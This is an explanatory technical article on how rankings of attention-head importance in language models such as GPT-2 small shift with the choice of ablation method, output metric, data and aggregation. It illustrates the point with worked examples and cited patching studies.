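# How the Measured Importance of Attention Heads Depends on the Metric and the Data

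## What goes into an importance score for an attention head

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Much of the prediction depends on attention heads, small units in each layer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total. To learn which heads matter, a researcher disturbs one head, measures how the model's output changes over many inputs, and combines the changes into a single number, the head's importance score. Sorting the heads by this score gives a ranking.

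In an early example, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) switched off the heads of a translation model one at a time. Of the 96 heads in one part of the model, only 8 changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when switched off, and switching off 4 of those 8 improved it.

### From a head's output to a probability

The model keeps a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) at every token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then computes a result from the vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The heads within a layer work in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream.

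Where a head's information comes from depends on its attention weights. These are positive numbers, one for each position up to the current one, and they add up to 1. (A head "attends to" a token when it puts a large weight there.) What information moves depends on a learned matrix. In a simplified version of the notation in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, head h adds this to the stream at position i:

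output_h(i) = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_h(i, j) · x_j · W_h

Here x_j is the layer's input vector at position j, a_h(i, j) is the attention weight and W_h is the head's matrix.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

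P(t) = exp(logit_t) / Σ_u exp(logit_u)

Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and Ferrando and colleagues explain that every head contributes its own term, up to a normalisation step that rescales the total. A head also affects the logit indirectly, because later layers compute their outputs from a stream that already contains the head's contribution. Disturbing a head and then running the rest of the model captures both effects.

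### Ways to disturb a head

The crudest intervention is zero ablation, which replaces the head's output with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this gave noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over some set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and leaves whatever stays the same, so the result depends heavily on the set. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name always appears twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that some name repeats, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

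Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other input, so that later layers receive something the head really produces.

In activation patching, researchers choose that other input deliberately, so that the two prompts differ in one detail. For example, the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt that should continue with "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the heads' outputs. The second runs it on the corrupted prompt. The third repeats the second but overwrites one head's output with the stored one. If the third run moves the answer back towards "Mary", the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the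 two prompts.

Researchers can also copy a head's output from the corrupted run into the clean one, which amounts to resample ablation with a hand-picked partner. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that copying clean into corrupted tests whether a head's output is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted into clean tests whether the behaviour needs it. Suppose either of two heads can do a job alone. Both look unimportant when corrupted one at a time, because the other still works, but both look important when restored one at a time in the corrupted run, because either is enough to bring the behaviour back.

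Even zero ablation can be implemented incorrectly. Each layer of GPT-2 small joins the outputs of its 12 heads and multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removed part of every head's output. Huang compared its scores with those from zeroing the slice before the mixing, on a task where GPT-2 small has to repeat the fourth word of a short list. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.057, and their top fives had no head in common. Two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would also have no overlap in their top fives about 84% of the time, so the faulty program identified the top five heads no better than chance.

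### The score and its four choices

Write M for the original model, M_h for the model with head h disturbed, and m for some measure of how well a model does on an input x, oriented so that higher is better. (A quantity where lower is better, such as the loss, enters with a minus sign.) The per-example effect of the head is

Δ(h, x) = m(M, x) − m(M_h, x)

It is positive when the disturbance hurts and negative when it helps. If "Mary" leads "John" by 3.5 logits in the original model and by 2.9 after the ablation, the effect on that prompt is 0.6. The importance score combines the effects over inputs from a distribution D:

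S(h) = Agg_{x ~ D} Δ(h, x)

where Agg is a rule such as the mean. So anyone who computes a score has made four choices: the intervention that turns M into M_h, the metric m, the data D and the aggregation rule Agg. When patching runs from clean to corrupted, the starting point is the damaged run, and the effect becomes the metric after patching minus the metric before it, so that a useful head still gets a positive number.

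Published scores fill these slots in quite different ways.

| Score | Intervention | Metric | Data | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues, masking | Zero ablation | Accuracy | Sentence pairs from an inference test | Signed mean |
| Michel and colleagues, gradient | Tiny change to a multiplier on the head's output | Loss | Training data | Mean absolute effect |
| Huang | Zero ablation | Log-probability of the right continuation | 100 word-copying prompts | Signed mean |
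| Zhang and Nanda | Patching, clean into corrupted | Logit difference, among others | 500 name prompts | Signed mean |

The gradient score estimates the effect of ablating a head instead of measuring it directly. Michel and colleagues give each head a multiplier ξ_h, which is 1 in normal operation and 0 when the head is off, and compute the average of |∂Loss/∂ξ_h|, the steepness of the loss at ξ_h = 1. A single forward and backward pass per batch scores every head, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each. However, the slope at 1 may not predict the loss at 0. Michel and colleagues also rescale the scores within each layer, which can change how heads from different layers rank against each other even though the underlying measurements are the same.

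The meaning of an importance score depends on all four choices, so "Head 9.9 has importance 0.6" is incomplete unless all four are stated.

### Indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about head importance comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the small task in the patching example. The model reads a sentence with two names, one of which is repeated, and has to predict the other. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates with slots for names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference (right minus wrong) was 3.56.

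To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt with three random names, but let the change reach only one chosen target, such as the logits or a later head. This variant of activation patching, called path patching, separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. They found 26 heads of seven types. The table gives each head's layer number and then its head number, both counted from zero.

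| Type | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
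| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little by default; as a group, make up for name movers that a researcher has removed |

Two of these types complicate any importance score. Disturbing a negative name mover improves the logit difference, so its signed score is below zero even though the head affects the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over and the negative heads reduced it less. An ablation score measures how much worse the model does after the remaining heads have adjusted, which can be far less than what the head contributes when the model is intact.

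The list of 26 heads is a good reference, but it isn't definitive. When every other head is mean-ablated, the 26 heads keep 87% of the model's logit difference. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the 26-head circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues also say that their choice of eight backup heads was arbitrary.

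### Comparing two rankings

If a change of metric or data gives a new set of scores, the natural question is how far the ranking has moved. Two measures do most of the work. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses the position of every head. With n heads, no ties, and d the difference between a head's two positions,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest heads in one ranking that are also among the k highest in the other, so it ignores everything below the cutoff.

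These can come apart badly. Take ten heads, A to J, and two scores that agree on everything except the order of the first four:

| Head | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by score 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank by score 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Four heads have moved by two places, so Σd² = 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/990 = 0.90. Despite this high correlation, the two most important heads are A and B under score 1 and C and D under score 2, an overlap of zero. At k = 4 the overlap is perfect, so overlap should be reported with its cutoff. The opposite can also happen. If A and B stay on top and the order of the other eight is reversed, the top-2 overlap is 1 but ρ drops to −0.02.

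More heads make the problem worse. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, if the first five trade places with the next five and the rest keep their ranks, ρ is 0.9995 even though the two top-five lists have no heads in common. Noise can also lower ρ without any important disagreement, because many heads typically have effects close to zero and their order is unimportant.

Two scores can be strongly correlated overall and still disagree about which items rank highest. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares two scores for how strongly pairs of heads connect. These scores don't measure importance, but the same statistical point applies to scores that do. Across all pairs, the rank correlations between the two scores were between 0.84 and 0.89, depending on the type of connection. Among pairs in the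 top 3% of either score, they were −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Part of that drop is an artefact, since selecting pairs that rank high on either score favours pairs on which the scores differ. Still, the top pairs, which were the ones of interest, differed substantially between the two scores.

Researchers measure overlap in different ways. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) compares lists of the top ten heads using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both lists. Two lists that share five of their ten heads therefore score 5/15, or 0.33, rather than 0.5. The paper also compares the smallest groups of top heads that make up half of the total importance, so the number of heads in each group depends on the scores.

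### What people do with a ranking

One use of importance scores is pruning, which means deleting heads to make a model smaller and faster. Michel and colleagues deleted the lowest heads in their gradient ranking first, and could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT, a text-classification model, before performance noticeably suffered. Deleting half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster. Which heads rank lowest, and so get pruned, depends on the score. In *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), pruning by a gradient score mostly removed heads in the lower layers, whereas adding a measure of how spread out each head's attention is led to removals throughout the network. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) chooses which heads to replace using several scores, including how much a head's attention varies between inputs, and notes that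 this variance score does not measure functional importance.

Importance scores are also used to find circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Here the top of the ranking matters. *Beyond Patching* (2026) tests methods by having each rank all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and comparing the ranking with the 26 IOI heads. For each IOI head, the test computes the share of heads ranked at or above it that are among the 26, then averages those shares. A random ranking would score about 0.18. This test treats the 2022 list as correct, including its arbitrary parts. For instance, Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced head 0.10 with head 0.5 among the duplicate token heads when they recomputed the scores for that type.

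The most ambitious use of an importance score is to say what a head is for. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) ablated heads in Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model, and found that head 27.28 came first both on a copying task and on binary addition. It labels the head "token copying", partly because a separate test on English text had shown it copying tokens at 2.6 times the average rate for the layers under study. The separate test is needed because a high score on a copying task doesn't by itself show what a head does. The prompts in Huang's copying task follow the pattern that defines induction heads, in which a sequence appears, starts again, and the model has to continue it. The five highest-scoring heads were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Their effect held up on prompts not used to select them, averaging 0.412 nats (the unit of log-probability), against 0.029 for five random heads. But none of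 the five is among the induction heads that Wang and colleagues identified in the same model, and Huang does not claim that they compute induction. Some of their effect may be general disruption, which would damage the model's output on almost any task.

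## How each output metric measures the same change

Removing an attention head shifts the logits of many tokens, and a metric reduces those shifts to one number. Metrics do this differently, so a head can rank first on one metric and score zero on another, even with the same prompt and ablation. Most of these disagreements follow from the softmax function, so we can predict them with algebra without running an experiment.

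### From logits to metrics

Let δ_i be the amount a head adds to the logit of token i, including whatever it adds through later layers. Removing the head subtracts δ_i. If the model originally gives token i the probability p_i, the new probability is

p′_i = p_i exp(−δ_i) / Z, where Z = Σ_j p_j exp(−δ_j)

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Let t be the correct next token, r a chosen wrong token, and δ̄ = Σ_i p_i δ_i the head's average contribution across the vocabulary, weighted by the original probabilities. In the effects of removing the head below, a positive number means that removal hurts, except for KL divergence, which is never negative.

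| Metric | Exact effect | Effect when δ is small |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | δ_t − δ_r | δ_t − δ_r |
| Log-probability | δ_t + log Z | δ_t − δ̄ |
| Probability | p_t (1 − exp(−δ_t)/Z) | p_t (δ_t − δ̄) |
| KL divergence | δ̄ + log Z | ½ Σ_i p_i (δ_i − δ̄)² |

Removing the head subtracts δ_t from the logit of token t and δ_r from the logit of token r, so the logit difference shrinks by δ_t − δ_r whatever the starting probabilities. The log-probability formula is log(p_t/p′_t), which is also the rise in the loss, because the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token. Substituting p′_t into p_t − p′_t gives the probability formula. When δ is small, exp(−δ_t) is about 1 − δ_t and Z is about 1 − δ̄, so exp(−δ_t)/Z is about 1 − δ_t + δ̄.

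KL divergence averages log(p_i/p′_i) over all tokens, weighted by the original probabilities. Each logarithm equals δ_i + log Z, so the average is δ̄ + log Z. To second order, log Z is −δ̄ plus half the variance of δ under p, so the δ̄ terms cancel and KL is approximately half the variance. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) derive the same quadratic form for small changes to a model's input tokens. They explain that KL is at its minimum, zero, when nothing changes, so its slope there is zero and the squared term dominates. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) extends the quadratic form to small changes in a model's internal vectors, to which the logits respond almost linearly.

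Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so adding the same constant to every δ_i doesn't change any value in the table. It does change δ_t, which is the effect a researcher measures when the metric is the answer's raw logit. Nanda warns in *Attribution Patching* that raw logits therefore have no absolute scale, although they can work well enough for comparing similar inputs.

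### Three heads on one prompt

Suppose that, on the earlier prompt about John and Mary, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, "John" 0.3 and one other token 0.1. Head A adds 1 to Mary's logit, head B adds 2 to each name's logit, and head C subtracts 1 from Mary's.

| Head | δ (Mary, John, other) | Probabilities after removal | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
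| A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.36, 0.48, 0.16 | 1 | 0.523 | 0.244 | 0.123 |
| B | (2, 2, 0) | 0.37, 0.18, 0.45 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.234 | 0.294 |
| C | (−1, 0, 0) | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | −1 | −0.291 | −0.203 | 0.109 |

Without head B, Mary is still twice as likely as John, so the logit difference doesn't change. But the other token's probability rises from 10% to 45%, the biggest change in the table, so B ranks first on KL. B's importance depends on the question, because it strongly affects whether the model predicts a name but not which name it prefers. Zhang and Nanda, who are interested in the preference between names, argue that a head that boosts every name, though important, should not count as part of the IOI circuit, and that using the logit difference excludes it.

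A and B get nearly the same score on log-probability, although they raise Mary's probability in different ways. Only differences between logits affect the output, so adding 2 to both names is equivalent to subtracting 2 from the other token. B therefore raises Mary's probability only by suppressing a competitor. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a flaw of log-probability, because promoting an answer and suppressing its competitors probably involve different mechanisms. The logit difference reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a head that lowers John's logit by 1 gets the same score as A. No metric based on the probabilities can distinguish a head that raises the answer's logit from one that lowers every competitor's logit by the same amount, because both produce the same probabilities.

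Head C is harmful on this prompt, where Mary is the right answer, and three of the metrics give it a negative score. KL gives it 0.109, almost as much as A, because squaring removes the sign. The small gap between A and C comes from the softmax, whose probabilities change fastest near even odds. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that, in a choice between two answers, lowering the favoured answer's logit produces more KL than raising it by the same amount, as long as that answer stays ahead. The same asymmetry appears here, since removing A lowers Mary's probability from 60% to below 50%, while removing C raises it further above 50%.

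The small-δ formulas work well for A and C but poorly for B. Half the variance is 0.12 for A and C, close to their exact KL values, but 0.18 for B, where the exact value is 0.294. The order of the two distributions also matters once effects are large. Putting the disturbed distribution first would raise B's KL from 0.294 to 0.408.

KL scores don't add up across heads, either. If the effects of A and C add, removing both leaves the output unchanged. Their logit-difference scores correctly sum to zero, but their KL scores sum to 0.232. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which uses KL to check whether a model still works after supposedly unimportant parts are removed, considers the case where two components cancel, so that both can be removed together without affecting the output but neither can be removed alone. When heads reinforce each other, summing their KL scores understates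 the joint effect. Removing two copies of A gives a KL of 0.469, nearly four times the KL of removing one.

### The same head on different prompts

A head that always adds 1 to Mary's logit has the same effect on the logit difference every time. Its score on the other metrics depends on how likely Mary was to begin with.

| Original probability of Mary | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability | KL |
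|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.935 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.620 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.132 | 0.059 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

If a head changes only Mary's logit, by 1, the log-probability changes by almost 1 when Mary is unlikely and by almost nothing when Mary is nearly certain. The probability changes little in either case, because its slope with respect to the logit is p_t(1 − p_t), which is largest when p_t is one half and zero when p_t is 0 or 1. KL also shrinks when the model is confident. *Learning to Infer* (2026) proves that if no logit changes by more than c, KL is at most e^(2c) times the probability that the original distribution gives to everything but its top token. With Mary at 0.99 and c = 1, this limit is 0.074, and the actual KL is a tenth of that.

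On any one prompt, log-probability and probability rank heads in the same order, because both effects depend only on the answer's probability after the intervention. They can disagree when averaged over prompts. Suppose one head adds 1 to the answer's logit only on prompts where the answer has a probability of 0.01 with the head intact, and a second head does so only where that probability is 0.9. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the first head scores about six times as high as the second on log-probability, but the second scores about twenty times as high as the first on probability. The two heads score equally on logit difference.

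Probability can fail to detect negative heads when clean activations are patched into a corrupted run. If the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, patching in a negative head can lower it by at most 0.01, however strongly the head pushes against the answer. The logit difference has no such lower limit. Zhang and Nanda conclude that probability must miss negative components whenever corruption takes the answer's probability close to zero.

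Probability can also hide partial progress. Nanda notes that models spread their computation over many components, so a single patch rarely restores most of a behaviour. With two possible answers, a patch might restore half of the lost logit difference, moving it from −8 in the corrupted run to −3, when the clean value is 2. The right answer's probability would then rise to only 0.047, against 0.88 in the clean run, and a researcher who looked only at probability could easily dismiss the component.

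KL also exaggerates the gap between large and small effects. With Mary at 0.6, a head that adds 0.1 to Mary's logit has a tenth of A's effect on the logit difference and about a thirteenth of its effect on log-probability, but only about a hundredth of its KL. If one head adds 0.1 on every prompt and another adds 1 on one prompt in ten, they have the same average effect on the logit difference, but the second has about ten times the average KL.

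### Accuracy and rank

Accuracy is 1 when the model ranks the correct token first and 0 otherwise, so it changes only when a disturbance moves that token into or out of first place. In the three-head example, Mary leads John by log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 logits. Head A contributes 1 logit to that lead, so removing it puts John ahead. If A contributed 0.6, removing it would leave Mary ahead, and its accuracy effect on this prompt would be zero. Removing C increases Mary's lead, so C also has zero accuracy effect, even though it lowers the probability of the correct answer.

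B's accuracy score depends on how the other 10% of the probability is distributed among tokens, which doesn't affect the logit difference, log-probability, probability or KL. If a single token holds all of it, removing B raises that token to 45%, above Mary's 37%, and accuracy falls from 1 to 0. If it is spread evenly over ten tokens, each rises to only 4.5% and Mary stays first. If accuracy only requires Mary to beat John, B scores zero in both cases.

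Thresholds also distort how credit is shared among heads. Suppose three heads each contribute 0.5 to Mary's lead of 0.69. Removing any one leaves Mary ahead, so all three score zero, even though removing any two puts John ahead. If earlier disturbances have already reduced the lead to almost nothing, a head that contributes little can look decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploring a model for these reasons, but they accept accuracy for confirming that a finished circuit still gets the answer right.

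The rank of the correct answer can take more values than accuracy, but it changes only when the answer and another token switch order. Removing either A or B moves Mary from first to second place, so they are equally important by this metric.

Averaging over many prompts smooths out the steps. A disturbance of size s that pushes against the top token changes it wherever that token's lead is smaller than s. If leads are spread fairly evenly near zero, the share of such prompts is roughly proportional to s, while KL is roughly proportional to s². The rate of changed answers should therefore grow with the square root of KL, so a disturbance with a hundredth of the KL can still change a tenth as many answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds this relationship in compressed models. The fitted exponent is 0.497 at low divergence, against a predicted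 0.5, and rises to 0.550 above 0.25 nats. Most of the changes are swaps between the top two tokens. The paper does not study missing heads, but the same argument applies to them.

Even over many prompts, accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts "flips", answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, whereas the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two kinds. It classes accuracy as a measure of capability, and flips and KL as measures of distance from the original model. But flips, like accuracy, register a change only when an answer crosses the threshold between right and wrong. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives the example of a "yes" whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85, which the flip rate misses.

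### KL divergence and the loss

If the next token turns out to be i, removing the head raises the loss by δ_i + log Z. KL is the average of exactly this quantity, weighted by the model's own probabilities. So if the next token is a random draw from the model's own distribution, the expected rise in loss equals the KL. Now suppose the token comes from some other distribution q, such as the text people actually write. The expected rise becomes

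Σ_i q_i (δ_i + log Z) = KL + Σ_i (q_i − p_i) δ_i

The second term is positive if the head pushes towards tokens that the model gives too little probability, and negative if it pushes towards tokens that the model gives too much. For head A, the term is q_Mary − 0.6, and the KL is 0.123 whatever the value of q_Mary. If Mary comes next 80% of the time, removing A raises the expected loss by 0.323. At 60%, the loss rises by 0.123, the same as the KL. At 40%, it falls by 0.077, because the head was making the model too confident in Mary.

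The same formula shows that C is harmful only because Mary is always the right answer in the IOI prompts. Removing C therefore lowers the loss by 0.291. If people continued the sentence with "Mary" only 60% of the time, C would help calibrate the model's confidence, and removing it would raise the expected loss by 0.109.

The disagreement between KL and loss on real text depends partly on the model's calibration, meaning whether events it gives a 60% probability happen 60% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that next-token probabilities are generally well calibrated after pre-training and become less so with later training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests whether confidence matches the correctness of whole answers in three versions of one model. The version trained on preferences between answers, using direct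 preference optimization, was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version trained only to imitate example answers did better. KL is therefore a riskier substitute for loss in a chat model than in its base model.

KL matches the average rise in loss only if the model is calibrated overall and the head's contributions are unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose Mary follows 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 40% on the other half, and the model assigns Mary a probability of 60% on all of them. The model is calibrated on average, but a head like A reduces the loss if it acts only on the first half and increases the loss if it acts only on the second, even though its KL is the same in both cases.

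*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that larger models achieve a loss more than 1 nat lower than GPT-2's, so GPT-2's distribution must be far from the true one. This gap is large compared with the effects in the three-head example. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026), which scores whole layers rather than heads, expects KL and loss to give very similar results when the reference model is strong. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured both on web text and got different results for the same heads.

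KL has a statistical advantage over loss. A text has only one next token at each position, and the measured change in loss depends on which token it is. For head A, the change is +0.523 if the token is "Mary" and −0.477 if it is anything else. With Mary at 60%, the average is 0.123 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so it takes about 16 prompts to bring the standard error down to the size of the effect. For a head that adds only 0.1 to Mary's logit, it takes about 1,650 prompts. KL averages over all possible next tokens, so it avoids this sampling noise, though it still varies from prompt to prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* recommends KL partly for this reason, even for researchers who care about the loss, provided that the model's distribution approximates the real one well enough.

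### The case for logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to compute several metrics, since each takes little compute once the model has run, and to trust the logit difference most when they disagree. They argue mainly that logits are the natural unit for a transformer, because each logit is nearly a sum of separate contributions. A head can therefore easily add 1 to the lead of Mary over John. Multiplying the lead by 1.5 or adding 20 percentage points to a probability is harder, because the head would have to adjust its output to what the rest of the model was doing. A head that always takes 1 logit away from the repeated name should get the same score on every prompt, and it does so only under the logit difference. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

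The logit difference between two names cancels out the effect of heads that only help the model predict that a name should come next, so the researcher can study one mechanism at a time. It also captures partial contributions that don't change the top answer.

The argument is weaker when a head's output depends on how large the lead already is, as Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge. Treating all prompts equally is also not always desirable. If Mary already has a probability of 0.99, removing a head that adds 1 logit hardly changes what the model writes. Someone pruning a model may reasonably want that head to score close to zero, as it does on log-probability and KL.

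The logit difference can also improve when a patch only does damage. In a corrupted run the model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so anything that disrupts the run and flattens the logits will improve the difference. In an extreme example from Nanda, the logit difference is −x on the corrupted prompt and x on the clean one, so setting every logit to zero "recovers" half of the gap. A subtler problem can arise when the clean prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted one is about the Colosseum, because the model may look up the two facts at different positions. Patching at one position could bring in information about the Eiffel Tower, while patching at another merely destroys information about the Colosseum, yet both raise the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome".

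Heimersheim and Nanda's comparison of metrics lists log-probability as free of this problem, while Nanda says that log-probability can have it too. Both can be right, depending on the damage. Suppose the corrupted run gives Mary a probability of 0.01, John 0.98 and another token 0.01. Damage that flattens the distribution over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens improves the logit difference by 4.6 but lowers Mary's log-probability by 6.2. Damage that lowers only John's logit to Mary's level improves the logit difference by the same amount but raises Mary's log-probability by 3.5. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the two answers separately to see which one has changed.

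### Tasks without a single wrong answer

The logit difference requires choosing a wrong answer, and that choice can decide the ranking. In the three-head example, B scores 0 when the wrong answer is John, but it scores 2 and overtakes A when the wrong answer is the other token. Nanda suggests comparing the correct answer's logit with the average logit of a set of similar tokens, such as the other options in a multiple-choice question or a long list of first names. If the set is John and the other token, A and B both score 1. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a variant for questions with four options, comparing the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four. This detects components that work by lowering the logits of the wrong options.

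Some tasks have many right answers. For example, any two-digit number above 17 correctly completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". For such tasks, *Beyond Patching* adds up the probabilities of all the right completions and subtracts those of the wrong ones. The result lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare when the model gives the listed answers very different amounts of total probability. However, a difference of probabilities saturates like a single probability, and it doesn't cancel the effect of a head that raises both right and wrong answers. Head B scores 0.117 instead of 0 on the probability of Mary minus that of John.

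KL can be computed without specifying any answers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) recommends it because it works for any next-token prediction. It also suits the paper's method, which removes connections between components one by one and keeps each removal that worsens the metric by less than a set threshold. With the logit difference as the target, the method can remove negative heads and appear to improve on the original model. In one run, the remaining network's logit difference fluctuated between 1.5 and 5.0, around a reference value of 3.55. KL can't fall below zero, so it penalises a network that exaggerates the behaviour as well as one that loses it.

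The case for using KL is clearest for open-ended text. Liu and colleagues discuss a line of Dante that a model could translate in several ways, so tracking one token would mean choosing one phrasing arbitrarily. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) removes attention heads and measures the average KL over whole responses to open-ended prompts, which have no clearly correct answer. The intact and ablated models both process the response that the intact model wrote, so differences in earlier wording don't build up. If the intact model samples its responses from its full distribution, the average KL also equals the expected increase in loss on those responses when the heads are removed.

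KL's drawback is that it measures faithfulness to the original model rather than success at a task. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes a hypothetical model that finds a good answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. The part that adds the noise is unimportant when measured by the loss but important when measured by KL. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly complain that KL picks up a lot of variation a researcher may not care about. A KL-based effect can be positive or negative when clean activations are patched into a corrupted run, because Zhang and Nanda define it as how much the patch reduces the output's KL from the clean output. But a positive value means only that the output has moved closer to the clean output, including any mistakes in it.

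KL also fails with simple gradient scores such as Michel and colleagues', because its gradient is zero at the intact model and every head would score zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) avoids the problem by using task-specific metrics. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) can still use KL because it averages gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, where the output differs from the original and the gradient is no longer zero.

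## Experiments that change only the metric, or the definition of success

To measure how much the metric alone changes a ranking of heads, a researcher has to score the same runs in several ways, keeping the model, prompts and intervention fixed. Zhang and Nanda did this for activation patching. Other comparisons also change what counts as success, for example from answering a question correctly to predicting ordinary text. The rankings in those comparisons differ more, but the differences are harder to interpret.

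### Three metrics on the same patching runs

Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 small and 500 IOI prompts. They corrupted each prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", then patched in one clean head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its average effect was two standard deviations above or below the mean effect of all heads. They also tried replacing the first "John" and the first "Mary" with random names. Beyond IOI, they tested the greater-than task, in which the model completes the end year of a war, and a task in which a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function by naming the right argument.

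| Task and corruption | Detected by probability | Logit difference adds | KL adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second "John" changed | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, negative head 10.7 | Negative head 11.10 | Negative head 11.10 |
| IOI, first "John" and "Mary" changed | 9.9 | 9.6, 10.0, negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 | 9.6, 10.0 |
| Greater-than | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 10.4 | 6.9, negative head 10.7 |
| Python documentation, final position | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.5 | 2.3 |

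In all four rows, probability detected no head that the other two metrics missed. With the first corruption, the three metrics give different results for only one head, 11.10, which probability missed. To count as negative, a head's effect on probability had to be more than two standard deviations below the mean, which is below 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. The corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03, so the lowest possible effect was about −0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which means it removed nearly three quarters of the remaining probability rather than the roughly 90% required.

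A fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 is a shift of about 1.3 logits against the right name, which was large enough for the logit difference to detect. Probability has even less room to fall when the corruption is stronger. After Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the original answer had a probability of 0.0005. No head could then score below −0.0005, and probability missed both negative heads, which the logit difference still detected.

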